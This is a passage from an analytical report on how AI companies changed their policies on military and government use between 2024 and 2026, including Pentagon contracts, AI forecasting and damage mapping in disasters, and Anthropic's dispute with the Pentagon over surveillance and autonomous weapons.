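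Anthropic gave up treating governments on equal terms, but it did not break a promise to stay out of warfare, because it had never made one. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists what the company considers when choosing agencies, including their legal powers, their safeguards, their willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight they face. The list doesn't mention specific countries, but few authoritarian governments could meet the oversight criterion.

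Intelligence analysis is also closer to fighting than the policy suggests. Anthropic said that early warning of military activity would create an opportunity for diplomacy. It may well, but an army can use the same warning to move its guns. In a war abroad (case D), a developer that allowed this kind of analysis for one side would be giving that side direct military help, even if its AI were not used in any weapon.

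### Meta and Palantir in November 2024

In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) reported that Oracle was using Llama to build a tool to help technicians repair aircraft sooner, and that Scale AI was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Gizmodo pointed out that the decision departed from Meta's acceptable use policy and followed reports that the Chinese military had used Llama.

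Meta soon extended the offer to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes group. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) announced in September 2025 that Meta was adding France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and NATO and EU institutions. Meta said it would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government".

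Meta kept its general ban on military use, and the licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, states it in almost the same words as before. Whether soldiers may use the model therefore depends on their country, so that from September 2025 a French officer could use Llama but a Brazilian officer could not. Making exceptions by country was the most explicit way any developer took sides in these two years, and it also ended Meta's promises about warfare and equal terms.

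In practice, though, Meta has little control over which armies use Llama. Kaplan presents this as an advantage because governments can download the model, train it further on secret data and install it on devices in the field without sending anything to an outside company. Although Meta's licence favours one side, an army that Meta has not approved can do the same. Chinese military researchers apparently did so while Meta's ban on military use still applied to everyone.

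Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon the same month, putting Claude inside Palantir's software at Impact Level 6, a security accreditation that few companies hold. Anthropic and Palantir listed uses such as finding patterns in large amounts of data and helping officials decide faster while keeping their authority over decisions. Anthropic's representative spoke of bringing "responsible AI solutions" to classified work. Palantir's chief technology officer was blunter and promised an "asymmetric AI advantage to the U.S. government and its allies", meaning one that their opponents lack. A company that helps provide this advantage is siding with the United States and its allies.

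### Google removes its weapons pledge

In February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 principles and dropped its list of applications it would not pursue. Google's *Responsible AI* announced three general tenets, on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Google promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks", but it did not mention weapons.

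In 2018 Google said that it was not developing AI for use in weapons, so it could not have built a system that aims and fires interceptor missiles (case C). Under its 2025 principles it can, if its own assessment is favourable. The principles no longer ruled out any particular military use, though the company kept separate prohibitions in its product terms.

Google gave up a fixed limit on how far its military work could go. It gave up less than OpenAI had, because it had never promised to avoid military work altogether. Anthropic and OpenAI had both moved towards military customers earlier, but they still had written bans on weapons.

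### The $200 million agreements

OpenAI's Pentagon contract came first, in June 2025. OpenAI said the work would improve administration, including healthcare for service members and their families and the handling of purchasing data, and would support "proactive cyber defense". All of it had to comply with the company's usage policies. The Pentagon's contract notice, which DefenseScoop quoted, described prototypes for national security problems in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's announcement did not mention warfighting, but both descriptions may be accurate, since a broad contract can begin with modest projects.

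On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each company could receive up to $200 million, according to MeriTalk, but that amount was not guaranteed. The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, for a variety of mission areas. Engadget's *US government is giving leading AI companies a bunch of cash* reported that the head of the office said AI would help the department maintain "strategic advantage over our adversaries". xAI also made its products available for the government to buy, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Meta was not among the recipients, but agencies could already download its Llama models.

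These agreements broke no written promises, because the companies had already withdrawn those that would have prevented them, but they changed the kind of business the companies were in. Selling an army an ordinary subscription could still be considered the private trade that the Hague conventions did not restrict, but building prototypes for warfighting at its request is hard to describe that way. Google had recognised this difference in its 2018 and 2025 principles, which both consider custom work separately from general-purpose tools. The agreements also left the companies' usage limits in place, which the Pentagon later tried to remove by demanding "all lawful uses".

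### The case for helping democracies

The companies gave similar reasons. In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development", guided by freedom, fairness and respect for human rights. Four months later, Google wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and listed the same values, with equality in place of fairness. Ma (2024) had already reported in July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was calling for "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI". Clegg named China as the competitor, saying that it was investing heavily in its own open models and that one country's models would probably become the world standard.

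In its national security principles of July 2026, OpenAI said that its duty is to all of humanity and argued that helping the United States and its allies serves that duty. It reasoned that authoritarian states will develop or obtain advanced AI anyway, and that if the United States and its allies go without it, the balance of power could shift against human rights and the rule of law.

The argument is coherent, but it depends on American allies being democracies and on the American government behaving like one. OpenAI concedes that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It says strategic alignment may count in their favour but should not decide the matter alone. Meta's practice of consulting the American government about new countries raises the same problem, since a government chooses its military partners for many reasons besides whether they are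 democracies.

*(Ir-)Responsible by Design*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, objects to leaving the decision to either the companies or the US government. International law requires states to review new weapons, and a company's own limits can be a useful precaution but cannot replace that review. The paper also raises the concern that the people these systems are used against have no voice in a bargain between the Pentagon and American firms. This is a serious weakness in the democratic argument for letting the government decide, because only American voters, and not the civilians harmed, can remove a president who misuses AI abroad.

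There were also commercial reasons. Suchman and Myers West both pointed to Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. Davutoğlu puts more weight on governments, which came to treat frontier models as a strategic capability and used export controls to limit who could buy advanced chips. She argues that companies can lose their neutrality even if they keep their mission statements, because states now depend on their products. Her account helps explain why the companies would find it hard to reverse the change, but it explains less well why OpenAI dropped its ban so early, when the Pentagon was still only tentatively exploring language models.

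### Whether the policies are vague on purpose

Shoker, whom OpenAI often asked for feedback on its military rules, thinks the vagueness is deliberate, because it preserves "optionality" for the companies' leaders. She advises readers to be suspicious when a company says its technology has no "offensive" or "kinetic" use, because software that finds a target is as much part of the weapon as the trigger is.

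Much of the wording supports her. Felix would not say what OpenAI's ban on harm covered. Anthropic can relax its rules whenever the result is adequate "in Anthropic's judgment", and Google only has to weigh benefits against risks. Anthropic also left a lot out of its public account of its exceptions. On its exceptions page in March 2026, it still gave foreign intelligence analysis as the only example and said the ban on malicious cyber operations remained, but its policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations. The page and the policy are compatible only if "malicious" does not cover hacking by a government that Anthropic has approved, which a reader of the page could not have known.

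Other texts fit her argument less well. The bans that OpenAI and Meta had in early 2024 were blunt, and both companies loosened them before the end of the year. A company's leaders keep their options open as long as they can rewrite the rules, however precise those rules are. OpenAI has also become more explicit since Shoker left. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned the development, procurement or use of weapons, "including conventional weapons". The 2026 principles define mass domestic surveillance and answer the question that Felix avoided, stating that they do not rule out offensive military operations or help with targeting.

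OpenAI's leaders still have plenty of discretion, but they now exercise it when they approve customers. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, anyone who wants to use its services for national security needs the company's approval, and OpenAI may grant chosen partners exceptions to its other rules. The company says these decisions will build up like case law, but it has promised to share the precedents only within the company, so outsiders will struggle to hold it to them. Contracts are also hard to check. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of its Pentagon deal that year.

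Shoker's claim about motive is harder to test. OpenAI said it wanted clarity, and a policy team may write broad rules because it can't foresee every use. Shoker was well placed to know the intent, but she says she draws only on public reporting and offers no internal evidence of it. Whichever explanation is right, an ally planning for case D can infer little from a published rule about what the developer will allow a year later.

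### Chinese developers

Less is publicly known about Chinese companies. The Belfer Center reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, to generate military simulations automatically. Anyone can download open weights, so this does not show that DeepSeek helped or even knew, just as the reports about Llama do not show that Meta helped the Chinese military.

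Chinese law compels domestic companies to cooperate with state security agencies on request, and a policy called military-civil fusion ties the civilian AI industry to the armed forces. Since 2022, companies have also had to register with a national filing system any algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. DeepSeek could promise to stay out of warfare or to treat all states alike, but it could not reliably keep that promise if its own government objected. American developers could still refuse defence work in 2025, although their government had powers to compel them that it had not yet tried to use.

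A country allied with neither the United States nor China would struggle to find a neutral supplier in either. It could download weights from Meta or DeepSeek, but Meta's licence would forbid the country's army from using Llama.

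## AI in natural disasters, 2024 to 2026

Governments and AI companies had few disputes over access during the natural disasters of 2024 to 2026. Most of the AI with measured results consisted of weather models that forecast storms and image models that look for damaged buildings. These models can do little outside their own task, so they are not frontier AI, and their results are only indirect evidence of how emergency access to a frontier model would work. The evidence on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT is thinner and consists mostly of workshops, message counts and anecdotes.

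### Battlefield software after Hurricane Helene

Hurricane Helene struck Florida's Gulf Coast in late September 2024, and its floods and landslides destroyed towns as far inland as the Appalachian Mountains. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the North Carolina National Guard asked the Army's 18th Airborne Corps for help. Soldiers from the corps left for western North Carolina on 3 October, according to the U.S. Army's *Elements of XVIII Airborne Corps and Fort Liberty support Hurricane Helene relief* (2024).

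The corps also used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, which gathers data from many sources and displays it on a map. C4ISRNET's *How the Army is using AI during Hurricane Helene relief* (2024) reported that Helene was the first hurricane for which the military used it. Maven mapped road closures, mobile phone outages and supply needs, which helped officials decide where to send medical supplies and how many truckloads of water an area needed. It also tracked the troops, who numbered 7,600 from 18 states by 7 October. Staff no longer had to type this information into spreadsheets and then search them.

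The Army already had access to Maven, and American forces may help with a disaster at home when civilian authorities ask, under an arrangement called defense support of civil authorities. The military sent its data to FEMA and other responders. It tried to use public data as far as possible and to avoid anything specific to the battlefield, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response*.

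No measurements are available of Maven's effect on the response to Helene. Officials told reporters that it was helping them respond faster, but they declined to give specific measures of success. Their claim is plausible, since one shared map is quicker to read than several spreadsheets. Officials also described Maven as a tool for combining and displaying data, so its use after Helene provides little evidence about general-purpose models.

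### Google's weather model and Hurricane Melissa

The evidence is much better for hurricane forecasting. The National Hurricane Center, which issues the official US forecasts, gets predictions from Google's WeatherNext model under a research agreement between Google and NOAA, the centre's parent agency. NOAA supplies data and the output of its own models, and evaluates each new version of WeatherNext. Google runs the model, sends the centre forecasts in near real time and displays them on a public website, Weather Lab. This resembles tasked use because Google runs the model itself and delivers the results, but the centre receives a steady stream of forecasts instead of setting individual jobs.

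A traditional weather model starts from current conditions and solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. WeatherNext also starts from current conditions, but it estimates what comes next from patterns in decades of past weather, which takes far less computing. In 2025 it produced 50 versions of each forecast, so forecasters could see how likely each outcome was.

Hurricane Melissa was hard to forecast. In late October 2025 it was a weak storm in the Caribbean with little wind to steer it, and forecasts from traditional models shifted between a weak landfall in Haiti and a stronger storm heading for Jamaica. According to Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026), Google's model gave an 80% chance five days ahead that Melissa would hit Jamaica at Category 5, the highest strength, and a nearly 100% chance three days ahead. Melissa reached Jamaica on 28 October as a Category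 5 storm, with winds that tied the Atlantic record for a landfall.

The National Hurricane Center's official forecast was a little more cautious about the storm's strength. It predicted Category 4 five days ahead and Category 5 almost three days ahead, according to *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a presentation by Reinhart, one of the centre's senior specialists. Four days ahead, its predicted track was off by only 11 nautical miles (about 20 kilometres). In its published reasoning that day, the centre described its track as "roughly a blend" of Google's model and a weighted average of several models.

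Google's model predicted Melissa's track considerably better than every other individual model, and about as well as the official forecast or slightly better. The official forecast was more accurate than all the models, including Google's, at predicting the storm's strength up to four days ahead. These comparisons can't fully separate the forecasters' skill from the model's, because the forecasters were using the model. The main older American model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), repeatedly predicted that Melissa would turn out to sea. Its average five-day track error for the storm was over 500 miles, according to the meteorologist Michael Lowry, quoted in Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025. Here’s What That Means*.

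Results for a whole season are more reliable than results for one storm. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the centre's annual review of its own forecasts, compared the models on the same set of forecasts. Some models finish after the forecast deadline, so the centre takes their previous run and shifts it to the storm's current position. The table gives average Atlantic track errors in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).

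| Forecast, Atlantic 2025 | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Google's model | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Weighted average of several models | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| European physics-based model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| GFS | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 |

Five days ahead, the error of Google's model was less than half that of the GFS but almost the same as that of the European model. At three days, its error was about a third smaller than the European model's. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts, and Google's model was not yet available for the first two storms. It did better still in the eastern Pacific, where its five-day error was 87.3 nautical miles, compared with 111.9 for the official forecast and 159.1 for the GFS.

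Wallace Hogsett, the centre's science and operations officer, warned against judging a model by one storm. He said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that AI models gave very valuable guidance on Melissa, but traditional models did better in other cases. He expects the two to be most useful together because they make different kinds of errors. Results from the next season seem to support him. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Google's model had matched the official forecasts of storm strength up to 6 September 2026, but the weighted average of several models had been more accurate than both.

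The benefit to people in the storm's path is harder to measure than the forecast's track error, which doesn't show how many more people would have died with a later warning. The centre provides forecasts for nearly 30 countries, and Jamaica's weather service used the centre's early warning to alert the public. The service's head, Evan Thompson, said early evacuation saves lives. Preliminary figures put deaths at 45 in Jamaica and 93 across the Caribbean, and damage in Jamaica at $8.8 billion.

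Google is also bringing its cyclone research to the weather agencies of the Philippines, Taiwan, Indonesia and Vietnam. Its *Towards a world where no one is surprised by a natural disaster* describes how the aid groups GiveDirectly and the International Rescue Committee used Google's flood forecasts in Nigeria and Bangladesh to hand out cash before the water rose.

### Damage scores in Jamaica and Colombia

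After a storm, relief agencies need to know which buildings it damaged. Analysts can compare satellite images by eye, but in a large disaster this takes so long that agencies have to choose which areas to check first. To speed up this work, Google Research, the UN satellite centre (UNOSAT) and UN Global Pulse, the UN's data and innovation office, built a tool that scores the damage to each building. In tests on nine recent emergencies, the tool let the team cover a larger area on average, according to UN Global Pulse's *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response*. UNOSAT began using it in real emergencies in late 2025.

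On 25 October, three days before Hurricane Melissa made landfall, Jamaica's disaster office requested satellite images through an international sharing scheme, according to International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica*. A UN team then processed dozens of images covering 3,776 square kilometres, roughly a third of the island, and used AI to give preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings. In a later check, the AI's assessments scored 0.84 to 0.94 for similarity, where 1 would normally mean a perfect match, according to UN Global Pulse.

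The tool scored 385,000 buildings, many of which may have had little or no damage. The satellite company ICEYE estimated that about 191,000 buildings were damaged across the whole island. It used radar, which works through cloud, and gave its data free to government agencies and aid groups. The two figures cover different areas and use different methods, so they can't be used to confirm each other.

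A similarity score also doesn't show how many badly damaged homes the tool missed or whether aid arrived sooner, both of which matter to relief workers. The tool does seem to save labour. Google says it saves specialists weeks of work each time UNOSAT uses it, though Google helped to build the tool and has an interest in a good result.

UNOSAT also used the tool to assess damaged infrastructure after floods in Colombia in February 2026. The public evidence comes mainly from Google, which describes the assessment as rapid, and there seem to be no accuracy figures like those for Jamaica. By then or soon afterwards, the tool had been deployed 11 times in nine countries. Colombia is therefore better evidence that UNOSAT was using the tool regularly than of how well it worked.

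### What disaster managers do with ChatGPT

Evidence about general-purpose models comes largely from the companies that sell them. On 29 March 2026 OpenAI held a workshop in Bangkok for 50 disaster managers from 13 countries in South and Southeast Asia, who worked for governments, international bodies and non-profits. Its partners were the Gates Foundation, the Asian Disaster Preparedness Center and DataKind, a non-profit that helps charities use data. OpenAI's *Helping disaster response teams turn AI into action across Asia* (2026) describes how the participants explored building custom versions of ChatGPT and reusable workflows for situation reports, needs assessments and public messages. The announcement mentions no priority service or other special terms for their governments.

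OpenAI also published figures from its own data on how the public used ChatGPT during storms. In Sri Lanka, messages about the cyclone rose 17-fold during Cyclone Ditwah. In Thailand, message volume during Cyclone Senyar in November 2025 rose to 3.2 times the level of earlier months. These figures show that people turned to a chatbot for help, but not whether the answers were right or whether any official relied on them.

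OpenAI planned a second phase with "pilot deployments and deeper technical collaboration". When the group met again in Bangkok on 11 and 12 June, it concentrated on building prototypes and looked at how AI agents could fit into disaster management systems, according to *UPRI Explores Experimental AI Workflows and Prototyping*, an account by the UP Resilience Institute, which took part. OpenAI Academy's *APAC Disaster Management AI Skills Jam* (2026), a set of exercises for the event, advised participants to practise afterwards with public, non-sensitive material. That is sensible for a class, but real relief work also involves names, addresses and medical needs. DataKind's *From Complexity to Capability* (2026) argues that access to tools is not enough without training, good data practices and a clear idea of which decisions people must make.

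American emergency managers seem to be at a similar stage. A 2025 study by Argonne National Laboratory found that very few had access to AI products or used them, according to a researcher interviewed in RAND's *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026). She said more recent anecdotes suggest many are now experimenting with models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, within any limits their employers set. No government appears to have published results comparable to the hurricane centre's table of errors for these models' use in a disaster.

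### RAND's survey of the market

AI products for emergency management are available, so a shortage of them does not explain the lack of use. In 2026 the research organisation RAND published a survey of the products on sale, as part of the AI for Disasters and Emergencies (AIDE) Initiative. The Markle Foundation, a charity, started the initiative with RAND and Aspen Digital to help American emergency managers and the groups they work with adopt AI responsibly.

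For their survey in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) divided the field into 45 task areas, of which 20 concern response, 16 recovery and nine preparedness. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they looked for products by querying language models and company databases, searching the web, checking lists of conference exhibitors and asking people in the field. They had expected to find perhaps dozens of products but found 1,892 candidates. Removing duplicates and products outside the survey's scope left 1,179 products from 717 companies.

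Of the products, 53% support response, 36% support recovery and 12% support preparedness. The most common are situational awareness tools, which combine satellite images, sensor data, weather data and news to show what is happening. Many products also assess damage or summarise reports. Few help organisations coordinate or provide services that survivors use themselves. Gaps include reuniting families, clearing debris and managing the dead.

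Every task area has at least nine products, but most do one narrow part of a task, so an office may have to buy several and connect them. RAND calls this stacking. In a wildfire, for example, one product might track the fire and another the traffic, but staff would still have to work out which evacuation route was about to close.

Several other things hold back adoption:

- One product in five needs another product in order to work.
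- Most require technical staff and a constant internet connection, which a storm may cut.
- Most companies do not publish prices, and RAND could not assemble reliable costs even with a large research effort.
- Some 68% of the companies do not publicly advertise round-the-clock technical help.
- Nearly all the products raise some privacy concern, and few companies offer evidence about how they govern their AI that a buyer could check.

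A large city can handle these problems more easily than a small county with no technical or legal staff. The federal government is shifting more of the cost and management of disasters to states and local authorities, which may widen that gap. Jensen and colleagues recommend free training, an alliance of companies, funders and emergency managers, and an independent body to test products and supply template contracts.

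The survey covers products on the market, but RAND did not observe which ones agencies use or test how well they perform, and its search methods favoured companies with a strong online presence. More than 40% of the products are general-purpose tools not designed specifically for emergencies, but this category is much broader than frontier models. RAND lists it as an open research question whether large language models can effectively support emergency management.

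### Why access has caused little conflict

Developers can stay neutral more easily in natural disasters, mainly because they can help a country such as Jamaica after a hurricane without harming another. Relief work also rarely conflicts with developers' limits on weapons or surveillance. Google's 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons, for example, still allowed work on search and rescue.

The terms have also suited both parties. Google gives the hurricane centre forecasts and gets expert evaluations of its model and good publicity in return. These companies had little reason to refuse, and a government has no reason to compel a company that is already offering its product.

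Forecasts and damage maps are easy to share. Once Google has run its model on a storm, Haiti and Jamaica can both read the result without waiting for each other. A general-purpose model, however, needs computing capacity for each request, so the successful cases so far have not tested how to decide whom to serve first in a hurricane (case A).

Officials also kept control of warnings and evacuations. Google says that only national weather authorities issue official warnings, and the hurricane centre compares Google's model with many others. Google had no veto over evacuations and did not ask for one. If it had withdrawn its forecasts during Hurricane Melissa, the centre would have lost its best guide to the storm's track but could still have issued a warning.

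### Where it still could

Military systems are the most obvious source of trouble. The officials who ran Maven after Hurricane Helene wanted to make it an "enduring presence" for future disasters. They declined to say how relief work might help tune it for the battlefield, although one said that such practice would make them "more effective no matter where we go". A developer that allowed relief work but prohibited targeting would struggle to apply that rule to a platform that does both, especially if users got the model through a contractor. Barring the model from the platform would uphold the rule but could slow a rescue. A separate copy for civilian agencies, set up before a disaster, would avoid much of the problem.

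Searching for missing people requires names, unlike mapping phone outages. Location records that help rescuers could later help police find someone who was never in danger. The military used technology similar to Maven to monitor disease during the Covid-19 pandemic and to track individuals during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. A developer that prohibits domestic mass surveillance would have to decide whether the ban covers emergency searches of phone records and, if it permits them, when that permission ends. A contract could settle much of this by setting an end date and requiring the agency to delete the records.

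Disasters inside war zones would again raise the question of whether AI developers are taking sides. UN Global Pulse lists "complex emergencies" among the tool's deployments, a term that relief agencies generally use for crises that involve conflict. A map of collapsed buildings and open roads can guide ambulances, but an army can use the same map to check the results of its bombing or plan an advance. Someone would have to choose who may see the map, unless it were published and both armies could use it. Either army might also distrust a map that a Pentagon supplier such as Google helped to make.

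Finally, a government may come to depend on a free service that a company can withdraw. Google reduced this risk for hurricane forecasts in August 2026, when it published the code and weights of its cyclone models. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says that anyone may use them, including for official forecasting, and that a small version runs in a free online notebook. The notebook is also a Google service, but an agency with its own computers could keep running the published models if Google withdrew its service. The agency would still need current weather data and skilled staff, and its copy would gradually fall behind newer versions.

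A disaster office that builds its procedures on ChatGPT depends on a model that OpenAI can change or retire. The US government can also cut off foreign users of an American model at short notice, as its June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. A similar order covering ChatGPT would affect all 13 countries at the Bangkok workshop. Their disaster offices could prepare by testing the same procedures on a model whose weights they hold, and by making sure staff can still write a situation report without either model.

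## The missile attack question and Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, December 2025 to spring 2026

Military work, unlike disaster relief, led to open conflict over access. From late 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about the two uses of Claude that the company excluded: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything lawful. The talks collapsed in February 2026, and President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Claude.

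### The missile question

Emil Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and began examining Anthropic's contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration. He thought the terms of use were too restrictive. He said in a podcast interview, reported by The Republic, that he spent about three months presenting the company with scenarios to show where its limits might get in the way.

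One of these scenarios became the best-known episode of the dispute. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates it to early December. Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

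A defence official gave a slightly different version in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, saying the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting took place in January. The official, who was on the Pentagon's side of the dispute, paraphrased Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out".

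Anthropic called the story "patently false". A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have let its models support missile defence.

December is the more likely date because Michael also gave it in his court declaration, though he may have raised the scenario more than once. His podcast interview partly supports Anthropic. He recalled that when he described a Chinese hypersonic missile, the company answered, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that." Amodei may still have said something about a phone call before Anthropic offered the exception, and no transcript seems to be public. But both sides agree that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence.

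Michael next asked about a drone swarm, and Anthropic offered another exception. He concluded that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. The Pentagon then began to insist that Anthropic and its competitors allow all lawful uses.

### The January memorandum and the Maduro raid

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this demand, which Anthropic was resisting, into policy for the whole department on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he told senior officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave them 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

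Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. One of the memorandum's seven priority projects was to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. In a speech that month, reported by PBS, Hegseth dismissed AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

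Days before the memorandum, US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude both to prepare for the operation and during it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. No Americans died in the raid, but Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel had died.

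Officials said that after the raid, an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir, which supplied Claude to the military, whether Claude had been involved. The officials took the question as a sign of disapproval. According to Albergotti, a senior Palantir executive was alarmed enough to notify the Pentagon. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon. It also denied discussing them with partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

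Even if the officials' account is right, asking about a raid afterward is very different from blocking one. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had few other ways to learn whether customers were following its policy. A source told Axios that the company was confident the military had always complied. Still, a commander might reasonably wonder whether a supplier that asks such questions will object to future operations.

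### The ultimatum and the refusal

By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations. A senior official told Axios that one of the other three companies had agreed and that the remaining two were more flexible than Anthropic (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

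Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth's deputy, the Pentagon's top lawyer and Michael were among those who joined them. Hegseth said he would not let a company dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses. He gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt Claude. Amodei repeated that Claude could be used to automate missile defence and said the company's limits had never got in the military's way. Before the meeting, a defence official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic because "we need them and we need them now" (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026).

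In emails later released in court, Michael called the company's limits "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei objected that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. He wrote that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

The Pentagon made a final offer, presented as a compromise. Anthropic said the new wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company could not "in good conscience accede". He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other,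 since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other treated it as essential. He offered to keep supplying Claude with the two exclusions in place, or to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. DW reported that he also threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company comply. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day, and Anthropic said it would sue. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, a statement published on 5 March, Amodei (2026) promised to provide the models at nominal cost, with support from the company's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it.

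### Who should set the limits

A commander needs to know before an operation what the equipment will do. One Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Officials also argued that Anthropic's two categories had unclear boundaries. For example, if a program picks targets for a drone and a soldier has three seconds to object, the company's lawyers might call that a fully autonomous weapon and the military's lawyers might not, and the disagreement could come up in the middle of a battle.

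There is also the democratic argument that voters can remove a government that misuses AI, but not the head of a private company. Fortune (2026) quoted Michael as saying that a company selling AI to the Department of War has to let the department do "Department of War things".

Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He described the exclusions as "high-level usage areas", fixed in advance, which would not give the company a say over individual missions. That distinction works in clear cases, but when it is unclear whether an exclusion covers a mission, somebody has to interpret the exclusion, and Anthropic's answer would affect the mission whether the company wanted it to or not.

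Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it believed current models were too unreliable and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. It did not rule out such weapons permanently, and it offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted the offer. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings".

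The problem with this argument is that reliability changes and buyers can test it themselves. A judgement about the February 2026 models might be out of date a year later, but the exclusion would stay until Anthropic agreed to lift it. However, Hegseth had told his department to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, which makes the Pentagon's own testing harder to rely on.

The surveillance argument is stronger because it holds even if the models work well. Under current law, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. These records used to be too scattered to reveal much about most people. Amodei argued that AI can now automatically assemble them into a comprehensive picture of each person's life, across a whole population, and that the law has not caught up.

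Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But in his podcast interview, Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people", and said he needed a partner for autonomous weapons because "someday it'll be real". The Pentagon apparently wanted the option of doing some of what Anthropic counted as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

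The missile scenario is also a poor reason to drop the exclusion for domestic surveillance, because the government does not have to decide within 90 seconds whether to analyse the browsing records of millions of Americans. However, the exclusion covers only Americans, so it would not protect people in allied countries, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said the dispute was as much about politics as about military use. Financial disclosures also show that Michael held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Political or financial motives may help explain why the Pentagon went beyond cancelling the contract, but they don't weaken its argument about commanders and suppliers.

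### A missile attack under three contracts

Case C, the missile attack, is close to the question Michael asked. An intercontinental missile would leave the United States about 30 minutes to respond. In the version Michael told on the podcast, which involved the planned Golden Dome missile defence system, the country had only 90 seconds.

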